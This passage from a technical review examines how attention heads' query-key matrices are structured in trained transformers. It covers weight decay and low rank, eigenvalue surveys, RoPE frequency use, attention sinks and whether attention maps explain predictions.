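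Setting K equal to Q may have helped because it gives the QK matrix no negative eigenvalues, rather than because it makes the matrix symmetric. A matrix without negative eigenvalues is the exception to O'Desky's signature theorem, and it means tokens with similar vectors tend to attend to each other from the start. One control would be to flip the sign of half the rows of K, which would keep the matrix symmetric but give it as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

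### Why weight decay favours low rank

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²) to the loss, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength. The penalty depends on Q and K separately, but many pairs of Q and K give the same QK matrix. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without changing any attention score, by moving to a pair with a smaller sum of squared norms.

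With single numbers, the cheapest way to write a product w = qk is to give both factors the size √|w|, and the cost ½(q² + k²) is then |w|. For matrices, the lowest possible cost is the nuclear norm of QᵀK, which is the sum of its singular values:

nuclear norm of QᵀK ≤ ½(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²).

The two sides are equal when QQᵀ = KKᵀ. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that this holds wherever training comes to rest. At such a point the gradients for K and Q vanish:

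QG + λK = 0 and KGᵀ + λQ = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by Kᵀ gives QGKᵀ = −λKKᵀ. Multiplying the second by Qᵀ and transposing gives QGKᵀ = −λQQᵀ, so KKᵀ = QQᵀ. This equality matters even before training finishes, because with very small steps the difference between QQᵀ and KKᵀ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices.

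A nuclear-norm penalty lowers the rank because it pushes on every singular value with the same force, however small the value is. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer linear network. If the best unpenalised fit has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a penalty of λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.4 from each, stopping at zero. This leaves nonzero values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank falls from five to three. An ordinary squared penalty on a single, unfactored matrix would divide all five values by 1.4 and leave the rank unchanged.

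### How far trained heads follow the prediction

Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately, so the equivalence with a penalty holds only under simplifying assumptions. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested the prediction directly. They trained language models with 125 million parameters and a vision transformer, varying the decay only in the attention layers. They measured pseudo-rank, the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of their total. Pseudo-rank fell as decay increased, for both QK and OV matrices, and was noticeably lower at the common setting of 0.1 than with no decay.

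Some of this reduction appears harmless or even useful. With a decay of 0.1 in the other layers, the language models' perplexity was 11.72 with no decay in the attention layers, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that in Llama 2 7B, corresponding rows of Q and K have nearly equal norms and the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal. This suggests that weight decay has balanced the factors, but balanced factors can still have full rank. The theorem also requires the loss to depend on Q and K only through QᵀK. Under RoPE, the loss depends on a different product for each distance between tokens, so the argument shows only that Q and K have equal total norms within each rotation plane.

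*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a more recent test on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Stronger decay again lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, but the default decay of 0.1 left them close to full rank. The two results are compatible, since decay can lower the rank noticeably compared with no decay and still leave most of it intact.

O'Desky's survey also finds high effective rank using the participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, where σ are the singular values. The ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and equals the head width if all the nonzero singular values are equal. The median across the 9,512 heads is 48.5, and fewer than 1 percent of heads fall below 2. The participation ratio gives more weight to large singular values than pseudo-rank does. For example, if 64 singular values decreased linearly to zero, it would take about 50 of them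 to reach 95 percent of their total, but the participation ratio would be only about 36.

These heads are far from rank one, but a random head's ratio would also be below the full head width. For random Gaussian factors, the ratio is about n/(1 + 2n/N), where n is the head width and N is the residual stream width. This gives 55 for GPT-2 small and about 120 for the models with 128-wide heads, which supply half of the survey. The lowest value for any of the fourteen models is 51, which is above the observed median, so at least half of the trained heads concentrate their strength in fewer directions than a random head of the same shape. Weight decay could be responsible, but so could whatever the heads have learned, and only experiments that vary the decay can separate the two.

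### From an average tendency to a particular head

The training objective and the decay strength are the same for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so neither can explain why one becomes a previous-token head and another an induction head. Heads differ in their gradient coefficients βᵢⱼ, which depend on each head's current weights and on what the rest of the model already does. Saponati and colleagues treat these coefficients as constants or assume that they match in pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues make no assumption about what the loss rewards, so their result applies to every head but does not distinguish between them.

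Such derivations can predict how the average matrix should shift when the objective or the decay changes, and the controlled training runs confirm some of those predictions. Predicting a particular head's matrix would require following its own coefficients through training. Even the tendency towards symmetry has exceptions within a single model. In the decoders O'Desky studied, between 1 and 24 percent of heads, depending on the decoder, are no more symmetric than the random baseline.

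## Surveys of query-key matrices in pretrained models

Derivations describe how an average QK matrix should look, but a published model has hundreds of individual ones that anyone can measure. O'Desky's survey covers fourteen decoders from the GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and Mistral families. The six OPT models supply 4,944 of the 9,512 heads, so percentages for the whole sample depend heavily on that family.

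### Two humps of eigenvalues

O'Desky computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of every QK matrix. The signature theorem already guarantees equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but it leaves their sizes open. A histogram of the eigenvalues has two humps, one on each side of zero. Each hump resembles a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities and has a shape parameter and a scale parameter. In 5.8 percent of heads, at least one of the fitted humps peaks at zero.

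Random heads also produce two humps, so the humps alone are not evidence of learning. In a random head, the 128 rows of Q and K are nearly equal in length and, because random vectors in 768 dimensions overlap little, nearly orthogonal. If they were exactly equal in length and orthogonal, all the positive eigenvalues would share one value and all the negative ones would share its opposite. Chance overlaps spread these two values into two humps and, in a head of GPT-2 small's shape, leave a gap around zero. Training may have changed the shape of the humps, but O'Desky reports fits only for trained heads.

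Two other standard curves, the lognormal and the Weibull, fit about as well as the gamma curve, and the lognormal fits the two humps best in more than half of the models. O'Desky leaves open whether the gamma-like shape comes from the way heads are built, the optimiser, the training data or some combination.

An earlier survey of Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models sorted heads into six clusters by the histogram of their QK matrices' squared singular values, and found that a gamma curve closely fitted the average histogram of each cluster. O'Desky reports confirming this result, but measured the absolute values of eigenvalues rather than squared singular values. The earlier survey lacks a random baseline. In a random head of GPT-2 small's shape, the squared singular values have a variance of about one sixth of their squared mean, as does a gamma curve with a shape parameter of 6. The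 survey proposed its clusters as a way to speed up the search for circuits, but didn't test whether heads in the same cluster do similar things.

O'Desky also found that the singular values of a head's antisymmetric part correlate at 0.986 to 0.997 (model medians) with the absolute eigenvalues of its symmetric part when both lists are sorted in decreasing order. The sorting makes these correlations less striking, because two independent samples from the same smooth distribution would also correlate strongly once sorted.

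In larger models, singular values are more concentrated than in a random baseline. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as work in progress, continues the series that began with *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*. It divides each head's participation ratio by the head width, so that 1 means equal singular values and lower values mean more concentrated ones. Most GPT-2 heads are close to the value for simulated random matrices, but larger models have lower values, most clearly across the Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Matrix shape can't explain this trend, because the value for random matrices rises with the number of heads per layer, and larger models usually have more heads.

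The post's ratios may not be comparable with O'Desky's. The post describes its singular values as squared, but one of its formulas and the way its results scale with the size of the matrix entries fit only unsquared ones. It also interprets stronger concentration as functional specialisation, without measuring what any head does.

### The profile of a head

O'Desky describes each QK matrix by four shares of its squared Frobenius norm, which add up to 1 and form its "profile". The share a belongs to the antisymmetric part. To divide up the symmetric part, O'Desky pairs its largest positive eigenvalue with its largest negative one, the next largest with the next largest, and so on. A pair of sizes p and m contributes

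p² + m² = 2pm + (p − m)².

The term 2pm counts towards b, the balanced share. The term (p − m)² counts towards c if the positive eigenvalue is larger in magnitude, and towards d if the negative one is. Rotating the residual stream does not change any of the four shares.

In the two-dimensional head worked out earlier, the symmetric part has eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.2, so b = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and c = (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. The antisymmetric part has a squared norm of 0.32, so a = 0.32, and d is zero. O'Desky proves that every rank-one matrix has a = b and at least one of c and d equal to zero, so the possible profiles form a bent line. The only nonzero eigenvalue is positive at one end of the line and negative at the other, and a and b are both one half at the midpoint.

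Large random matrices cluster tightly at that midpoint, even though their rank is far above one. Trained heads are also far from rank one, but in every model except OPT-350M their profiles lie near the line and spread along it in both directions. O'Desky doesn't explain the exception.

The symmetric part has a squared norm of b + c + d, and the antisymmetric part has a squared norm of a. On the line, a = b, so the two differ by c + d. A head there is therefore more symmetric than a random one by exactly as much as one sign of eigenvalue outweighs the other. A head could also become more symmetric while its positive and negative eigenvalues stayed balanced, which would move its profile off the line, but trained heads mostly don't do this.

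O'Desky finds that in trained heads, the sorted positive eigenvalues are roughly proportional to the sorted negative ones, with a median relative error of 13 percent. O'Desky also proves that c or d approaches zero in large symmetric matrices whose positive and negative eigenvalues have proportional distributions. This explains one property of the line but not why a = b.

By O'Desky's classification, positive eigenvalues outweigh negative ones in 57 percent of heads, negative ones outweigh positive ones in 14 percent, and the two are nearly balanced in the rest. Positive eigenvalues dominate in about 75 percent of OPT heads but only 38 percent of heads in the other model families. In both BLOOM models and in Mistral Small, about half of the heads are nearly balanced, as random heads would be.

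O'Desky suggests these types may help classify what heads do, because they align with the main directions of variation among GPT-2 small's eigenvalue lists. But both the types and those directions come from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement isn't evidence about what heads do. The profile results come from a single-author preprint and have not yet been independently replicated.

### Antisymmetry and head function in GPT-2

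Li's survey, another single-author preprint without independent replication, does compare the matrices with behaviour. Besides the antisymmetric share of the norm, it uses a complex-eigenvalue measure, which we will call the rotational share:

D = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the QK matrix and Im λ is the imaginary part. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so its D is 0. An antisymmetric matrix has only imaginary ones, so its D is 1. A rotation of the plane by an angle φ has the eigenvalues cos φ ± i sin φ, which gives D = |sin φ|.

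A matrix can have a large antisymmetric share without being rotational. The two-dimensional head above has an antisymmetric share of 0.57, but its only nonzero eigenvalue is the real number 0.6, so D is 0. The random baseline for D in GPT-2 small is 0.608.

Li scored GPT-2 small's 144 heads on repeated random tokens and correlated these scores with the matrix measures. A duplicate-token head attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence.

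| Measure of the QK matrix | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Share of positive eigenvalues, by size | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

The duplicate-token result makes sense because matching a token with itself is a symmetric operation, and positive eigenvalues favour it. Previous-token heads have a higher antisymmetric share, which fits because "comes just before" is a one-way relation. As a control, Li scored how strongly each head's OV matrix copies tokens and found no significant correlation between that score and the antisymmetric share.

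Li had preregistered the opposite prediction for induction heads, that their QK matrices should be more antisymmetric than others because these heads continue a sequence in one direction. The prediction failed. Li's explanation, written in the analysis plan before the correlations were computed, is that the previous-token head has already dealt with order, so the induction head only has to match A with a copy of A.

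This explanation also assumes that the previous-token head writes its copy of A in roughly the same directions that encode A itself, because otherwise a matrix that matches A with A would not be symmetric. If the head writes the copy elsewhere in the residual stream, which would help the model tell a token from its predecessor, the induction head has to pair two different sets of directions, and its antisymmetric share would be close to 0.707, as for a random matrix. The negative correlation suggests that the two sets overlap somewhat, but measuring that overlap would be a more direct test.

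The correlation between antisymmetry and previous-token attention also varies across models. It is +0.47 in GPT-2 small but only +0.08 in OPT-1.3B and +0.13 in BLOOM-1b1. In the other four models Li studied, it is between +0.31 and +0.57.

### Previous-token heads under three positional schemes

Li compared positional schemes by taking the five heads with the highest previous-token scores in each model and ranking them by D among all of that model's heads. The table gives the median percentile of the five, where 1 is the most rotational head.

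| Model | Positional scheme | Median percentile of D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | 0.79 |

With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of nearby positions. A symmetric matrix can't score the previous position above the next one, but this doesn't matter in a decoder, which never attends to the next position. ALiBi applies its distance penalty outside the QK matrix, so the matrix needs no positional structure.

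Under RoPE, a head can favour the previous token by rotating its queries in each plane by the angle that one token of distance adds, so that query and key line up at a distance of exactly one. Suppose a head's queries and keys both read the same two orthogonal directions of the residual stream into the fastest plane, but the head rotates the queries by 1 radian, that plane's rotation per token. The plane's contribution to QᵀK is then a rotation by 1 radian, with D = sin 1 ≈ 0.84. In a very slow plane, the angle and D would both be close to zero.

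RoPE allows this solution but doesn't require it. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) proves that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token with any desired sharpness. In the paper's construction, every token has the same key, and the query is a rotated copy of it. The plain product QᵀK then has rank one and is symmetric, so D is zero, and all the information about order comes from RoPE's rotations.

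In Li's RoPE models, the strongest previous-token heads have a D of about 0.61, which matches the random baseline, while the medians for all heads are only 0.40 to 0.45. The previous-token heads therefore fall in high percentiles because most other heads have become less rotational, possibly because those heads learn to match content, which favours real eigenvalues. Previous-token heads depend less on matching content.

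Li looked for a more direct link to RoPE. In each plane, the score at a given distance is the sum of a cosine term, which is the same whether the other token comes before or after, and a sine term, which changes sign. The sine terms' share correlates with the previous-token score at +0.42 to +0.53 in the three RoPE models. Controlling for this share and the frequencies involved weakens the association between D and the previous-token score by 10 to 61 percent in the Pythia models and 70 to 98 percent in Llama 3 8B, depending on the estimator.

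But when Li paired the rotary coordinates at random in the Pythia models, which leaves QᵀK unchanged, the same controls still weakened the association by 31 to 38 percent on average. Controls using the true pairing weakened it significantly more in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039) but not in Pythia-1.4B. Much of the effect therefore depends on which coordinates RoPE rotates rather than on how it pairs them.

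All three RoPE models rank above all four others, and still do with the top one, three or ten heads instead of five. Only one of the 35 ways to choose three models out of seven gives this perfect separation, so the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. This is the smallest value a two-group permutation test on seven models can give, because no other split allows more arrangements. Li's test is one-sided, and counting separation in the opposite direction as well would double the p-value to 0.057.

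Even the 1/35 figure assumes that the models are independent, but the two Pythia models share their design and training data. Li reduces one confound by comparing models with the same head width. For example, GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B both have heads of width 128 and are close in size, but their percentiles are 0.14 and 0.85. The models still differ in many other ways, and only BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi. A survey of finished models can't isolate the positional scheme as the cause. That would require training models that differ only in their positional scheme. The survey also can't show whether a head needs its rotational structure to work, which Li's ablations address.

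### Which RoPE frequencies heads use

RoPE rotates each plane at a fixed speed, so researchers can measure which speeds a head relies on. Barbero and colleagues used ten Shakespeare quotations to measure the average length of the queries and keys in each of the 128 planes of Gemma 7B's heads. Most of the length was in the slowest planes. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fastest planes. One attends from each token to itself, and the other attends to the previous token. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

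Barbero and colleagues conclude that heads use fast planes to track position and slow planes to match meaning. A fast plane distinguishes neighbouring positions sharply, while a slow one gives almost the same score wherever a matching token appears. Li's weight measurements support the claim about position. In Llama 3 8B, a head's previous-token score correlates at +0.68 with how concentrated its sine terms are in fast planes.

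Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested the division between positional and symbolic heads by defining each type by its behaviour. They swapped blocks of tokens in prompts that list people and their favourite colours. A head is positional if its attention stays at the same positions after the swap, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. They also proved that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once only if it spreads its attention evenly.

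In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, symbolic behaviour is associated with slow planes and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. The fastest planes are associated with nearly even attention, whereas Barbero and colleagues found sharply positional heads there. Urrutia and colleagues also trained small one-head models with access to only some frequencies. Models with only slow planes did badly on a purely positional task, and models with only fast planes did badly on a purely symbolic one.

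Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object that a slow plane still encodes position, only more coarsely. They measure each plane's contribution to the score by its squared amplitude, which is the product of the squared lengths of the query and key in that plane. This is better than measuring queries and keys separately, because their relative scale in each plane is arbitrary. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the contributions were nearly uniform across planes before training and concentrated in slow planes afterwards. The contributions were also similar for general instructions and school mathematics problems, which suggests that the preference for slow planes is a property of the weights.

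Wu and colleagues propose that training selects frequencies to match the distances between tokens that depend on each other. They use 1 − cos(θr) to measure how well a plane that turns by θ radians per token separates a distance r from zero. This value rises until θr reaches π and then falls, so longer distances start to look like shorter ones. If the relevant distances extend up to W tokens, θ can be at most π/W for their order to remain unambiguous. Within that limit, a faster plane always separates distances better, so the best choice is θ = π/W. For dependencies of up to 100 tokens, the best plane completes a turn every 200 tokens.

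This result depends largely on the assumption that a single plane must remain unambiguous, but a real head can combine several planes. Wu and colleagues tested the result by training a two-layer attention-only model on artificial sequences made of blocks. Tokens in a block shared a hidden value, and the model always had to recover the token 16 places back. As the block length rose from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in the second layer fell roughly as 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted constant of π. Only the data changed between runs, so the experiment shows that the data caused the drop in frequency, which surveys of language models can't show. But natural text mixes many distances, so the theory doesn't predict a single best frequency for it.

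Heads in the same model also differ in how far back they attend. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that in a simplified retrieval task, the useful frequencies depend on the size of the window a head must cover. With the standard frequencies, the trained head used mainly one plane. Some heads in a large language model also use only a few planes.

The length of the training texts matters too. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) identifies a narrow band of planes at the boundary between positional use and retrieval of content. In models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the band lies at planes 21 and 22 with RoPE's usual base of 10,000, and at planes 14 and 15 with a base of one million. The band moves because the base sets how quickly the speeds fall from plane to plane, but the time per turn hardly changes: it is about 2,650 to 3,530 tokens with the smaller base and 2,650 to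 4,080 with the larger. Wu and colleagues' formula would give a figure of the same order of magnitude, 4,096 tokens, for dependencies as long as the whole training text.

This band may also limit a model to the text length it trained on. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* reports that models pretrained without the band were markedly better at retrieving a single fact from texts longer than those in training.

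Planes slower than the band barely rotate within a training text, and the older view that slow planes carry meaning fits them better. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which removing the rotation from these planes in a trained model did little harm. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotation in the slowest quarter of planes. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia, from 4.463 to 4.441, and hardly changed on a collection of instructions, from 6.443 to 6.442. Removing rotation from the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459 and 6.468. The differences are small and the published comparison gives one value per condition, so it is stronger evidence that the slowest planes can do without rotation than that removing it improves a model.

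## Attention maps and how far the weights predict them

RoPE's frequencies limit how a head's scores can change with distance, but an attention map shows where the head attends on a particular text. A map is usually drawn with a row for each attending token, a column for each attended token, and brighter cells for more attention. Researchers saw recurring shapes in these maps years before anyone surveyed the weight matrices used to compute them.

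### Recurring shapes

A previous-token head produces a bright diagonal line just below the main diagonal. An induction head also produces a diagonal line, but further below the main diagonal. On a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once, it is 99 places below, because each repeated token attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. A vertical line means many tokens attend to the same earlier token, and a bright block means the tokens in one stretch of text attend to each other.

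In early work from 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that attend at a fixed offset and others that follow a particular grammatical relation, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied GPT-2 small on Wikipedia sentences and found that 57 percent of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97 percent in some heads. They excluded this attention from their other measurements because it seemed to be a default for tokens with nothing relevant to attend to.

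Vig and Belinkov also showed that attention maps can easily mislead. Head 4.11 is a previous-token head, but of all 144 heads, its attention best matched grammatical dependencies, with 42 percent of it linking words that depend on each other. That is just how often neighbouring tokens in those sentences depend on each other. To detect such cases, they measured how much a head's map varies from text to text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Head 4.11 scored 0.004, the lowest of any head, so its attention depended on position rather than grammar.

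### Shapes found automatically in StarCoder2

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used an image model instead of inspecting attention maps by eye. They collected 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, while the models completed Java files. They trained the image model to reconstruct maps with half their area hidden, then used its internal summary of each map to sort every head's maps into clusters.

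The clusters contained the familiar diagonals and vertical lines. They also contained squares with bright diagonals, at several scales, which Katzy and colleagues believe are new. An image model trained on maps from one StarCoder2 model reconstructed maps from the other two with only moderately larger errors. This is weak evidence that the shapes are universal, because the three models belong to one family.

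When Katzy and colleagues fed the models random tokens as a control, few clear shapes remained and the squares disappeared. This shows that squares depend on the input, but it doesn't establish that they indicate meaningful computation, as Katzy and colleagues suggest they do. Java code is made of nested blocks, and a head that responds to those blocks could produce squares even if the model doesn't use its output.

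The maps contain some information about whether the model is right. A classifier given only the cluster of each head's map predicted whether a completion was correct with 55 to 60 percent accuracy for identifiers and for Boolean and string literals, on samples where guessing would give 50 percent. For line endings in the largest model, its accuracy was just over 70 percent.

Katzy and colleagues then silenced the heads that mattered most to the classifier. At best, this produced a net gain of 271 correct line endings among 2,000 predictions, half of which had originally been wrong. Silencing too many heads turned every correct prediction into an error. Silencing a head removes its entire output, so the gain can't be attributed to the shape of its attention map.

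### Attention sinks and their cause in the weights

Heavy attention to the first token, whatever that token means, is known as an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the name to attempts to process long texts efficiently. A model that keeps only the most recent tokens in memory works until it drops the first few tokens, when its perplexity rises by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in memory restores the model's performance.

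In GPT-2 small, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to specific parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant b to each query, so the score contains the term

b·Kxⱼ = (Kᵀb)·xⱼ.

This term raises or lowers the score of position j by the same amount for every token that can attend to it. Because the term differs between positions, the softmax doesn't cancel it.

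The term is unusually large at the first position because of the first layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The network turns the first position vector into a signal with extreme values in three of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. In most later heads, Kᵀb is also large in those three coordinates, so the product of the signal and Kᵀb is large.

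Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part at a time. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention to the first token from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query constants to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Exchange the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
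| Exchange the raw position vectors' directions at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own vector but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Zero the key-matrix columns for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Evenly spread attention would give the first position about 0.034. The processed position signal therefore accounts for essentially all of the sink, and the identity of the first token for almost none of it. With the query constants removed, the first position still receives about seven times the even share, so the heads must also favour it in other ways.

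This makes GPT-2's attention maps harder to predict from QᵀK alone. Their most prominent feature is that most of the attention goes to one token, and much of this effect depends on b, which QᵀK doesn't contain. Even correct measurements of every head's QK matrix may therefore not explain it.

Other models produce sinks without these parts. Llama models have no query constants, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how sinks form differently in the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward network amplifies enormously. Between 98 and 99.9 percent of vocabulary items develop extreme values in this way when placed first. Normalisation then shrinks the vector to ordinary size. By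 this point the vector is nearly identical in every text, and so is its key. Heads whose queries lie close to that key develop a sink.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, the sink appears at the same layer where the length of the first token's vector jumps, and called the jump a critical precursor. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time, and showed that a sink doesn't require such a jump. An extra normalisation step lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate lowered the largest activation to 153 and raised the share of heads with a sink to 61 percent.

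Head width had a much larger effect. With the total width of all heads in a layer held constant, the share of sinks rose from 11 percent for heads of width 8 to 46 percent for heads of width 128. Sun and colleagues suggest that a wider head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

Researchers still disagree about what sinks are for. One view is that a sink lets a head do nothing, since softmax weights must sum to 1 and the head can't withhold attention from every token. Another is that the model stores information at the first position and retrieves it later. Sun and colleagues' experiments with gates favour the first view. When they let each head scale its output according to the current token, sinks disappeared and perplexity hardly changed, as one would expect if heads had been using sinks to do nothing.

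### Do attention maps explain predictions?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the idea that an attention map shows which words a model used. In their models, mainly text classifiers, attention correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when that word is removed. They could also often shuffle a map, or search for a very different one, with almost no effect on the output.

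Part of this freedom follows from the architecture. In GPT-2 small, a head averages value vectors of 64 numbers, rᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. A change to the shares Aᵢⱼ leaves the result the same if it satisfies 65 equations, one for each of the 64 numbers and one to keep the total at 1. A token that can attend to more than 65 positions therefore always has other shares that give exactly the same result, which means the head's output can't identify a unique map. These alternatives may be close to the original, so the argument doesn't explain how different Jain and Wallace's maps could be.

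In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them. A trained head has to produce its maps for all sentences from the same Q and K, so an experimenter who freely chooses the attention shares for one sentence may create a map that no setting of the weights could produce. Such a map is little evidence about the trained model. They also argued that a map can be one explanation without being the only one, and *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses this point to defend attention-based explanations of legal predictions.

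The dispute has since moved towards experiments. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish explanations that seem plausible to people from ones that are faithful to what the model does. They treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the model.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of the language models they tested. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B and seemed to get worse in Llama 3.2 3B. Results were mixed in OPT-1.3B. They conclude that average attention describes a model's computation without controlling it.

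The intervention may have been weaker than intended. Adding the largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's share by about 7.4 before the shares are rescaled to total 1. A rise of only 16 to 24 percent after rescaling would mean that these tokens already received about 80 percent of the attention, which seems too high. Changing every head in the same way also can't show whether one head's map matters. Wang and colleagues' name-mover heads, for example, contribute to the IOI task by attending to the right name.

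### Bento's ρ and induction heads

If the weights produce the maps, they should predict at least some of a head's behaviour without any text. Bento's measure of positional capacity, ρ, is the most direct attempt for RoPE models. In symbols, it is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)K‖² / ‖QᵀK‖²

where Δ is the distance between two tokens, R(Δ) is RoPE's rotation at that distance and I is the identity matrix.

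A single frequency plane shows how it works. Suppose the two query rows are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles), and so are the two key rows. Multiplying by Qᵀ and K then leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, so only R − I matters. For a plane that turns by θ radians per token, with φ = θΔ, the rows of R − I are (cos φ − 1, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ − 1). Its squared norm is 4(1 − cos φ), and that of the identity is 2, so the ratio is

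2(1 − cos θΔ).

The ratio reaches its maximum of 4 at half a turn. At 0.01 radian it is about 0.0001, so a plane that slow has almost no effect on the score at that distance. A head has a low ρ mainly when most of its strength is in slow planes. For comparison, a random head with 32 planes, the usual base of 10,000 and a context of 2,048 tokens has a ρ of about 1.

The table breaks down Bento's results for induction heads by model.

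| Model | Correlation with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The direction makes sense because an induction head has to find an earlier copy of a token wherever it occurs, and a score that changes greatly with distance would make that harder. It also fits Li's finding that induction heads in GPT-2 small have relatively symmetric QK matrices.

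Bento's evidence doesn't establish its further claim that a low ρ is necessary for induction. In Mistral 7B, one of the ten strongest induction heads has a higher ρ than roughly 300 of the model's 1,024 heads. The correlations cover all heads, most of which barely do induction, so they partly reflect the ordering among those heads. Bento also doesn't control for layer, although both induction scores and ρ may vary with depth.

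The claim also conflicts with Bento's own interpretation of ρ as a capacity. A head with a high ρ can still ignore position if the inputs it receives have small components in the directions that RoPE changes most. Such a head could match tokens at any distance and do induction well. Looking for a low ρ therefore helps narrow the search for induction heads, but an analyst who discarded every head with a high ρ could miss some.

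Bento's YaRN test on Mistral 7B adds little, even on longer texts. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 5.4 for the unmodified model, 163 with YaRN on every head, and 130 with YaRN only on the half of heads with the highest ρ. Bento attributes the high values to the length of the texts, but the unmodified model's perplexity was low at the same length.

### Positional kernels in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 has no rotations, but in its first layer the weights allow a more detailed prediction. Each input there is a token vector tⱼ plus a position vector pⱼ. Leaving out layer normalisation, the exponentiated score of a query q splits into two factors:

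exp(q·K(tⱼ + pⱼ)/8) = exp(q·Ktⱼ/8) × exp(q·Kpⱼ/8).

The second factor depends on position, not on the token there. Dividing it by its total over all positions gives the head's positional kernel, which is the attention map the head would produce if the first factor were the same for every token. The actual map is this kernel multiplied by the first factor and rescaled to sum to 1.

Layer normalisation prevents an exact split because its scaling factor depends on the token and the position together. Approximating that factor typically moves only about 5 percent of a head's attention. The kernels depend weakly on the attending token, and many keep the same shape wherever that token appears in the text. Some concentrate on nearby tokens, and others spread over much of the preceding text.

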